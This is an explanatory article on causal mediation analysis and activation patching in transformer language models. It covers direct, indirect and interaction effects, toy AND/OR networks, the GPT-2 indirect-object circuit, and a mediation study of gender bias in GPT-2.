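# Causal mediation analysis of neural networks: measuring which internal components carry a model's behaviour

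## Transformers as systems of causes and effects

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. It developed in epidemiology and statistics, where the cause might be a drug and the outcome a recovery. Since about 2020, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, chiefly transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. In this setting, the cause is a change in the model's input text, the outcome is the resulting change in its prediction, and the mediator is an internal component. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain neural networks' behaviour by reverse-engineering their internal computations.

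Much of the evidence comes from testing one small language model, GPT-2 small (2019), on one kind of sentence. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. The steps from this prompt to the prediction show which parts of a transformer researchers can intervene on.

### From text to prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses them to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass.

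The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token's identity and position. This vector, called the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

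GPT-2 small has twelve layers. Each consists of twelve attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by an MLP module (short for multi-layer perceptron). If x is the stream on entry to a layer, the stream on leaving it is

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x) + m

where each h is the output of one head and m is the output of the MLP, whose input is the stream after the heads have added to it. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each module takes it in. Because the outputs add up, an experimenter can lift out one head's contribution and put another in its place without touching the other eleven.

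Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at every earlier position, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from, which the queries and keys determine, is separable from what it copies, which the values and output matrix determine.

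An MLP module processes each position separately. It typically contains four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the stream's numbers. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input, whether the component is a neuron, a head or a whole module. Because MLPs don't move information between positions, the architecture alone implies that any effect of the second "John" on the prediction after "to" must pass through at least one attention head.

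After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For any two tokens the total cancels, so the logit difference has a simple meaning:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [P(Mary) / P(John)]

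Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type. The mean logit difference was 3.56. In a single sentence, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's mean probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a book to". The logit difference compares only the two names.

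### A causal graph open to intervention

A forward pass is a fixed series of calculations, each of which depends only on earlier ones. It can therefore be drawn as a causal graph without loops, with a node for every activation and an arrow wherever one activation feeds into another. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treat a network this way, with the input as a common ancestor of all the nodes and the output as their common descendant. The program itself determines the graph's structure, whereas in medicine or economics such a graph is a hypothesis that may be wrong. The graph is also very dense, because every component adds its output to the residual stream, which all later components read.

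The researcher decides how finely to divide a network into components. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat the network's full computation as the complete causal graph and ask which units within it, from single neurons to whole layers, make useful mediators. The complete graph explains little by itself. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in a sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, including every weight, but that this knowledge doesn't help us understand why the model behaves as it does.

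The graph lets researchers intervene on the model. Geiger and colleagues define an intervention as replacing the rule that normally determines a variable with a constant. In a transformer, this means running the model up to the chosen component, overwriting its activation with other values and letting the pass continue. Earlier activations stay the same, and later ones are computed from the altered stream. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and set every variable in a neural network exactly, which nobody can do in a brain or an economy.

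The replacement numbers often come from a second prompt, in which case the procedure is called activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the source of the office sentence, describes three runs. The first run uses the original prompt and stores the model's activations. The second uses an altered prompt, for instance one in which "Mary gave a book to" replaces "John gave a book to", so that the right answer is now "John". The third uses the altered prompt again but overwrites one head's activation with the stored one. If the logit difference moves back towards "Mary", that head's activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for each of the model's 144 heads shows where the difference between the prompts matters.

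An older technique, probing, cannot show this. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as a feature of the sentence's grammar. Even if a probe could recover the repeated name from the activations at "to", later layers might not use that information. Vig and colleagues add that it is hard to separate what the probe learned from what the model learned. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues made an early attempt to add a causal test to probing. They trained probes on a recurrent language model, an older type, then used the probes' gradients to change the model's internal states and checked whether its handling of subject-verb agreement changed too. Patching consists entirely of this kind of causal test. Unlike a probe, though, it does not reveal what an activation represents, only how changing the activation shifts the logit difference.

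### Drug, aspirin and recovery

Overwriting a component shows that it can affect the output. Mediation analysis measures how much of the output change caused by a change in the input passes through that component, and how much through other paths.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or may strengthen or weaken the drug. The total effect measures the drug's benefit to the population, given how people now use aspirin. A manufacturer considering removing the side effect needs to know the direct effect, because it determines whether the drug would still work without the extra aspirin.

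The indirect effect, the part that comes through aspirin, is harder to isolate. An experimenter can block the aspirin route by holding aspirin intake fixed, but holding variables fixed cannot block the direct route and leave only the aspirin route. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment, so that any change in the outcome must be due to the aspirin.

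The example carries over to a transformer almost line by line.

| Drug trial | Transformer |
|---|---|
| A patient | A prompt |
| Giving the drug | Changing a word in the prompt |
| Aspirin intake | The activation of a chosen component |
| Recovery | The output, for example the logit difference |

On this reading, the third run of a patching experiment is Pearl's procedure. The altered prompt corresponds to the untreated patient, and the stored activation corresponds to the dose of aspirin the patient would have taken under treatment.

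That dose is hard to establish in people, because learning how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated requires treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people receive both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Pearl provided a sufficient set of assumptions, but Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, explain that some of them cannot be tested by any randomised experiment. Language models avoid this problem because, as Vig and colleagues note, the same prompt can be rerun under any intervention, so interpretability researchers can compute the effects that epidemiologists have to infer.

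The analogy is loose in one respect, because the drug story has a single intermediate variable of interest while a transformer has thousands, many of which feed into one another. An effect that is "direct" with respect to one head may still pass through a hundred other components before reaching the output.

Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect and a "total" indirect effect in 1992. Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate the problem by asking how much of the reduction in heart attacks among smokers who quit comes about without any change in blood pressure. Pearl adopted the pure direct effect in 2001, renamed it "natural", and extended the analysis to effects along any chosen set of paths. Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2020, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. The same basic operation then spread under several names.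 Geiger and colleagues, who study when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a network, call it an interchange intervention. Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 looked for the components behind a model's recall of facts, called their version causal tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list these names together with "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis". They advise against "causal tracing" because some people use it only for Meng and colleagues' variant, which corrupts the prompt with random noise. "Activation patching" is still in use: *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes it as a central experimental tool of the field, and *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, presents it as an application of causal mediation analysis. Strictly,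 patching is an intervention on a network, which only in certain forms measures a mediation effect.

### The indirect-object task

Mary is the indirect object in "John gave a book to Mary", so researchers call the task of predicting her name indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling fifteen templates with random single-token names, places and objects. A simple rule gives the correct name for every sentence: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

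GPT-2 small is good at this, though its measured accuracy depends on what counts as a success. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task to study the model's errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The figure is presumably lower because the right name must also rank above every other token.

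Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads and sorted those 26 into seven groups. Each head's label gives its layer and then its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Group | Heads | Role in the office sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
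| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "and", pick up that record and signal the repetition by this second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", collect the signal and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" (the S stands for "subject") |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of that name |
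| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the name movers' role when an experimenter disables them |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |

Oddly, the last group works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which helps it avoid heavy penalties in training when it is wrong.

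Changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters the input at only one position. The duplicate token and induction heads detect the change at that position, the S-inhibition heads move this information to the position of "to", and the name mover heads convert it into a change in the logits. A duplicate token head therefore affects the answer mostly through other heads, while a name mover head adds to the logits directly. Assigning these roles required experiments besides patching, including a study of what each head attends to and copies.

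The list covers only attention heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled the MLP modules one at a time, the model still did the task well, except when they disabled the first. When they disabled all the later MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task. The later MLPs therefore contribute something that the seven groups of heads don't account for.

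## Total, direct and indirect effects

In an ordinary forward pass, changing the prompt changes both a component's activation and the rest of the model. Patching makes it possible to run the model on one prompt with the component's activation from another. Two prompts therefore give four combinations of prompt and activation, and the total, direct and indirect effects are comparisons between the resulting outputs.

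### Four runs of the model

Let x* be the reference input and x the changed input. In most patching studies, x* is the corrupted prompt and x is the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour. From here on, x stands for an input, not the residual stream as in the earlier formula for a layer. Let M(x) be the chosen component's activation when the model runs on x. Let Y(x, m) be the output, a single number such as the logit difference, when the model runs on x with the component's activation held at m.

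In the office example, x is the prompt in which John gives the book, x* is the prompt in which Mary gives it, and Y is logit(Mary) − logit(John) in every run.

| Run | Prompt | Component's activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | x* | M(x*) | Y(x*, M(x*)) |
| Clean | x | M(x) | Y(x, M(x)) |
| Denoising | x* | M(x), copied from the clean run | Y(x*, M(x)) |
| Noising | x | M(x*), copied from the corrupted run | Y(x, M(x*)) |

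The clean and corrupted runs need no patch, because replacing an activation with its own value changes nothing. Five of the effects each compare two runs, and the interaction uses all four runs.

| Effect | Definition | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Clean minus corrupted |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Denoising minus corrupted |
| Total indirect effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) | Clean minus noising |
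| Pure direct effect | Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Noising minus corrupted |
| Total direct effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) | Clean minus denoising |
| Interaction | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*, M(x*)) | Clean minus denoising minus noising plus corrupted |

A denoising experiment therefore measures the pure indirect effect: how far the clean activation alone moves the output of the corrupted run. A noising experiment measures the total indirect effect: how much output the clean run loses when this one activation reverts. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove this correspondence and show that the two measurements differ by exactly the interaction:

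total indirect − pure indirect = [Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))] − [Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))]

The two brackets contain the effect of the same activation swap, one on the clean prompt and the other on the corrupted prompt. The interaction is how much the swap's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The total direct effect exceeds the pure direct effect by the same amount. In both pairs, only the "total" effect includes the interaction.

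Measuring all six quantities takes little more compute than measuring one. All components share the same clean and corrupted runs, and each adds two patched runs, so a full set of effects for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 290 forward passes per pair of prompts.

Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Pearl borrows the example of a contraceptive pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill's indirect effect is protective. If the direct effect were +3 on some scale of risk and the indirect effect −2, the total would be +1, and the share passing through pregnancy would be −200%. Such percentages are just as hard to interpret in a transformer, where a negative name mover head lowers the score of the right answer while the total effect raises it.

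### A network small enough to work by hand

A toy network with a single number in its stream shows how the effects come apart. The input x moves from 0 to 1. The mediator copies the input, so m = x, and adds its value to the stream. The input also reaches the stream directly, which gives

r = x + m

The output depends on a readout, a function applied to r. Three possible readouts are r itself, ReLU(r − 1) and min(r, 1). ReLU, which is common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. min(r, 1) is the smaller of r and 1.

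In the corrupted run, x and m are both 0, so r = 0. In the clean run they are both 1, so r = 2. The denoising run keeps x at 0 and sets m to 1, while the noising run keeps x at 1 and sets m to 0. Both patched runs give r = 1.

| | r | ReLU(r − 1) | min(r, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run, Y(0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising run, Y(0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising run, Y(1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run, Y(1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
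| **Total effect** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Pure indirect effect** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total indirect effect** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Pure direct effect** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total direct effect** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With the plain readout r, the mediator contributes 1 regardless of the input, so the pure and total effects are equal. With the other readouts, the two effects differ, in opposite directions. Because min(r, 1) = r − ReLU(r − 1), each number in the last column equals the number under r minus the number under ReLU(r − 1).

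In all three networks, the mediator copies x into the stream. Its measured effects differ only because the computation after it differs. An indirect effect therefore depends on both the component and the network around it, so two components that compute the same thing can have very different indirect effects.

### AND and OR arrangements

With ReLU(r − 1), the output is 1 only when x and m are both 1, which makes the readout a logical AND. Denoising sets m to 1 but leaves x at 0, so the output stays at 0 and the mediator looks irrelevant. Noising sets m to 0 in the clean run, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

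With min(r, 1), the output is 1 when either x or m is 1, a logical OR. Denoising m alone now restores the full output, while noising m has no effect because x is still 1. A researcher who used only noising would credit the mediator with all of the total effect under AND and none of it under OR. One who used only denoising would conclude the reverse.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising can identify different components, using a circuit in which A and B feed into C and only C reaches the output. If C computes A AND B, noising any one of the three breaks the behaviour, but denoising a single component restores it only if that component is C. If C computes A OR B, denoising any one of the three restores the behaviour, but noising a single component breaks it only if that component is C. They suggest that AND structures can arise in real transformers where a later head depends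 on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads back each other up.

Their imaginary circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows why C is easy to find in either direction. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron destroys the prediction. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects both words, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Patching a late component carries over the results of all the earlier computation that fed into it, so a large pure indirect effect for that component does not mean the earlier ones are unnecessary.

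Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Both properties depend on the values of the other variables. In the OR network, m is sufficient when x is 0 and unnecessary when x is 1, so the two results are consistent.

Real components seldom behave like exact AND or OR gates, and their interactions can be any size. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat AND and OR as special cases of a broader phenomenon, and found one name mover head in GPT-2 small whose negative interaction nearly cancelled its pure indirect effect. Running the measurement in both directions takes one extra forward pass per component and shows whether the choice of direction matters.

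### When direct and indirect effects add up

People often want to divide a total effect into a part that goes through the component and a part that goes around it. Adding and subtracting the output of the noising run gives one such division:

total effect = [Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))] + [Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))]

= pure direct effect + total indirect effect

Using the denoising run instead gives

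total effect = total direct effect + pure indirect effect

Both identities always hold. They differ in where they put the interaction. In the AND network, pairing the pure direct effect with the total indirect effect credits the mediator with the entire output, 0 + 1. The other pairing credits the direct route with all of it, 1 + 0. To keep the interaction separate requires three terms:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

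The pure effects therefore add up to the total only when the interaction is zero. The total is 0 + 0 + 1 in the AND network and 1 + 1 − 1 in the OR network, where the last term is the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example of the AND form, taken from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

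Pearl's own version of the identity, Theorem 3 of his 2001 paper, looks different because it uses only pure effects. It obtains the missing term by running the change backwards. Suppose x is now the reference and the input changes to x*. The pure indirect effect of this reverse change is

Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x))

which is the total indirect effect of the original change with its sign flipped. Substituting it into the first identity gives the theorem:

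total effect (x* to x) = pure direct effect (x* to x) − pure indirect effect (x to x*)

In the AND network, removing the mediator's signal from the clean run changes the output by −1, so the theorem gives 0 − (−1) = 1. In the OR network, the theorem gives 1 − 0 = 1. Pearl concedes that the relationship looks strange, but explains that it reduces to ordinary addition in a linear model because reversing a change there only reverses the sign of its effect. Subtracting the reverse indirect effect is therefore the same as adding the forward one.

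Linearity is more than addition requires. If the output is f(x) + g(m), the interaction is zero however curved f and g may be, because the mediator's contribution never depends on x. The simplest case with an interaction contains a product. For numbers x and m, if Y = ax + bm + cxm, the four-run formula leaves only

interaction = c (x − x*) (M(x) − M(x*))

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general result of the same form. The size of the interaction depends on how much the change of input shifts the component's activation, how much it shifts everything that bypasses the component, and how nonlinear the later computation is between the four runs. Transformers are nonlinear in several places, because attention multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input, neurons apply nonlinear functions, and normalisation rescales the whole residual stream. The direct and indirect effects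 are therefore unlikely to add up exactly to the total effect, though they may come close when the two prompts are very similar.

The size of an interaction depends on how the output is scored as well as on the model. Suppose the toy readout r is a logit difference, for which the interaction is zero. Exponentiating it gives a ratio of probabilities, and the four runs then give 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, with an interaction of about 2.95, even though the network is unchanged. Pearl also allows for effects that compare outputs by division instead of subtraction. On that scale the toy effects again combine exactly, since 2.72 × 2.72 is 7.39.

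### One name for two quantities

Pearl calls the pure indirect effect the "natural indirect effect", but some later authors use that name for the total indirect effect. In the AND network, the pure indirect effect is 0 and the total indirect effect is 1.

Recent work on transformers uses "natural indirect effect" in both senses. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) follows Pearl by keeping the model on its reference prompt and taking only one layer's activation from the other prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the term for the output lost in a noising run. They acknowledge in a footnote that this departs from Pearl, and justify it on the grounds that noising is common in practice. Usage is just as inconsistent in statistics. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional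 indirect effect* (2025) also defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment switched on in both terms, which makes it the total indirect effect.

The same patched run can yield a pure or a total indirect effect, depending on whether a paper measures change away from the original, "clean" prompt or towards it. The fairness study inserts an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the clean one, which is noising. It measures change away from the clean prompt, so it reports a pure indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure change towards the clean prompt, so for them the same run yields a total indirect effect. Theorem 3 shows that the two values are equal in size and opposite in sign.

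The type of indirect effect measured depends on which prompt the model was running on when the experimenter inserted the activation. The result is a pure indirect effect if the model was running on the reference input, and a total indirect effect if it was running on the changed input. Patching studies usually treat the corrupted prompt as the reference, so denoising gives the pure effect and noising gives the total effect. The review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* avoids the ambiguity by using the full names, with separate abbreviations for the pure and total natural effects.

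### Natural and controlled direct effects

"Natural" originally marked a different contrast. A natural direct effect holds the mediator at whatever value it would have taken under the reference condition. A controlled direct effect holds it at a value m that the investigator picks:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug then does nothing. If a doctor instead fixes the aspirin dose at an effective level, the controlled direct effect is positive. The AND network has the same structure, with a controlled direct effect of 0 at m = 0 and 1 at m = 1.

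For a single prompt pair, the pure and total direct effects are the controlled direct effects at M(x*) and M(x), respectively. The distinction between natural and controlled effects matters when averaging over many prompt pairs, because a natural effect uses each pair's own mediator value instead of one fixed value for all pairs. Holding a head's output at zero for every prompt and comparing the model's outputs on x and x* would measure a controlled direct effect.

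Which effect to use depends on the question. Pearl cites a US court ruling on employment discrimination, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". This describes a natural direct effect, because each applicant keeps their own qualifications instead of being assigned the same set as everyone else. In Pearl's version with sex in place of race, the indirect effect is how much the hiring of men would change if they had the qualifications they would have had as women, but employers still treated them as men.

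Indirect effects have no controlled counterpart, since no choice of m can shut down the direct route.

### Why trials cannot settle what patching can

An ordinary trial can measure controlled direct effects by randomising both the drug and the dose of aspirin. Natural effects are harder to measure, as a hypothetical population shows. Suppose a drug cures everyone who takes it, with or without aspirin. No patients take aspirin when untreated, but half would take it if treated. Without the drug, aspirin cures half the patients.

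To find the pure indirect effect, Pearl's procedure gives untreated patients the aspirin they would have taken if treated. If aspirin cures exactly the half of patients who would take it, half the population recovers and the effect is 1/2. If it cures only the other half, nobody recovers and the effect is 0. A trial that randomised the drug would give the same results in both cases, and so would a trial that randomised both the drug and the aspirin. Neither trial can therefore show whether the people who would take aspirin if treated are the ones who would respond to it if untreated.

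Pearl's formula for estimating the effect from such data multiplies the share of patients who would take aspirin by the cure rate of aspirin without the drug, giving 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is correct only if the tendency to take aspirin under treatment is unrelated to the response to aspirin without treatment, at least among patients with the same measured characteristics. Statisticians call this assumption cross-world independence, because it concerns what a patient would do in one possible world and how the same patient would fare in another. The assumption is untestable, and *Mediated probabilities of causation*, which relies on a version of it, describes it as strong.

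*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* sets out the assumptions needed to estimate average natural effects. Unmeasured factors must not confound the relationship between exposure and outcome, mediator and outcome, or exposure and mediator. The exposure must also not affect any factor that influences both the mediator and the outcome. According to the review, this last condition is often doubtful because an exposure usually works through several mediators.

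In a transformer the last condition fails almost everywhere, because the prompt affects the early heads, which influence both a later head and the output through the residual stream. Estimating mediation from passively recorded activations would therefore face a severe form of the epidemiologist's problem. Patching avoids it because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt, as Vig and colleagues point out, and so obtain Y(x*, M(x)) directly. Patching also gives an effect for each prompt pair, whereas a trial can at best estimate an average.

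### Exact effects on chosen prompts

Even when computed exactly, these effects depend on the choice of prompts. If a component has the same activation on both inputs, M(x) = M(x*), then its pure and total indirect effects are zero by definition, however much the model relies on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one. A zero effect may therefore mean either that the component plays no part in the task or that its activation did not change between the chosen prompts.

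Averages can also mislead when interactions cancel across prompts. Suppose a component sits in an AND arrangement on half the prompts and in an OR arrangement on the other half. Its pure and total indirect effects both average 1/2, and its interaction averages zero. These averages match those of a component that contributes 1/2 on every prompt, even though neither effect is 1/2 on any prompt here. Patching gives the effects for every pair, so researchers can check for this by looking at their spread.

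Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts used to obtain them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured effects on 1,000 pairs of prompts, which they generated with Wang and colleagues' code for the indirect-object task. A confidence interval around such an average describes the uncertainty about further sentences from the same generator. Another set of runs is needed to test whether a head has a similar effect when the sentence is a question or names three people.

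## A complete analysis: gender bias in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig and colleagues carried out the first full mediation analysis of a language model to find which parts of GPT-2 carry its associations between occupations and gender, such as its tendency to predict "she" for a nurse. They concluded that the effects are sparse (a few components carry most of them), synergistic (some components amplify one another) and decomposable (direct and indirect effects nearly add up to the total). The conference version by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, covered only sparsity, and a longer article added the other two claims. The evidence for the three claims is uneven, and the published numbers are detailed enough to show where it is weak.

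### The effect of one changed word

The worked example compares the model's predictions after "The nurse said that" and "The man said that".

| Prompt | P(he) | P(she) | P(he) / P(she) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The score is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For "nurse" this is he/she, and for "doctor" it is she/he. A score below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. Since scores vary widely between prompts, Vig and colleagues express each effect as a proportional change from the score on the original prompt:

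total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Here the "nurse" prompt is the reference input x*, and the "man" prompt is the changed input x. Measuring the effects for one neuron takes two more runs. For the indirect effect, the experimenter runs the "nurse" prompt again, but sets the neuron to the value it had under the "man" prompt. If this raised the score from 0.14 to 0.147, the indirect effect would be 0.147 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.05. For the direct effect, the experimenter runs the "man" prompt with the neuron held at its "nurse" value, and compares the score with 0.14. Vig and colleagues call these the natural effects and follow Pearl's definitions, so they are the pure indirect and pure direct effects.

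In this example, even an unbiased model would have a total effect well above zero. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would score 1 on that prompt. It should still prefer "he" after "man", and if its score there were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. The total effect therefore combines the stereotype about nurses with the correct knowledge that "man" goes with "he".

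### Prompts, components and models

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that" and "The [occupation] cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They used only professions that GPT-2 represents as a single token. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in a layer's representation of a word. GPT-2 small has 768 of these per layer, and they count the word embedding as layer 0. They patched neurons only at the profession's position.

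A reviewer of the conference version objected that verbs such as "cry" and "drive" may also carry gender associations (NeurIPS, 2020). The ratio score partly controls for this because the verb is the same in both prompts, so its influence cancels out if it shifts the logits equally after "nurse" and after "man". The same reviewer doubted that results from such simple sentences would hold for more complex ones, a concern the score does not address.

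The attention experiments used two existing sets of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Winobias and Winogender. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The score is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". Each probability is the geometric mean over the words in the continuation. The intervention changes "she" to "he". An unbiased model would have the same score for both pronouns, so here a total effect of zero does mean no bias.

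Vig and colleagues patched each head's attention weights rather than its output, so the indirect effects in these experiments include only the influence of changes in where heads attend. Any other effect of "he" or "she" on the continuation, for instance through their embeddings, counts as direct.

The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and a smaller "distilled" version, with a randomly initialised GPT-2 small as a control.

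| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, Winogender | Total effect, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 12 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 6 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| Small | 12 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 24 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
| Large | 36 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| XL | 48 | 25 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

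Vig and colleagues infer from the control that training causes the bias, and from the two pronoun datasets, Winobias and Winogender, that larger models are more biased. They filtered both datasets, removing every example with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the positive ones, which left 87 of 160 Winobias examples for GPT-2 small. Without the filter, that model's total effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12. Any model would have a positive average after this filtering, so the small gap between the distilled model and the control is weak evidence. The evidence that bias increases with size is stronger, because the increase also appears in the unfiltered Winobias data, where GPT-2 XL's total effect is 0.66.

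In the professions data, the logarithm of the total effect correlates moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is. For GPT-2 small, the average total effect is 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones.

### Selecting groups of components

Testing components one at a time does not show how many of them a behaviour needs. The 144 heads form more than 10⁴³ possible groups, which is too many to test, so Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts.

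Top-k selection measures each component's indirect effect separately, ranks the components and selects the k highest. For GPT-2 small, this requires 144 measurements over the dataset. The method can choose a poor group when two high-ranking heads have the same function, because the second may add nothing once the first is in the group.

Greedy selection starts with the strongest head, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining head raises the joint effect most. This avoids redundant choices, but choosing 10 heads from 144 takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 measurements. Greedy selection can also miss a pair of heads that work only together, since neither looks useful without the other. It is guaranteed to reach at least about 63% of the best possible group's effect, but only if adding components never lowers the effect and each addition brings diminishing returns. Vig and colleagues note that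 their effects do not meet these conditions. Greedy selection was too slow for neurons, so they used top-k and added neurons in sets of 96.

For attention heads, the choice between greedy and top-k selection makes little difference. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on the unfiltered Winobias data. In GPT-2 small, the tenth of the heads chosen by greedy selection had a joint effect of 0.111, and the tenth chosen by top-k had a joint effect of 0.108. The best of 1,000 random groups of the same size reached 0.080.

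### Where the effects are concentrated

On Winobias, patching ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of patching all of them. The first six heads that greedy selection chose were all in layers 4 and 5. In every GPT-2 model, the heads with large individual effects were in the middle layers. The randomly initialised model showed no such concentration.

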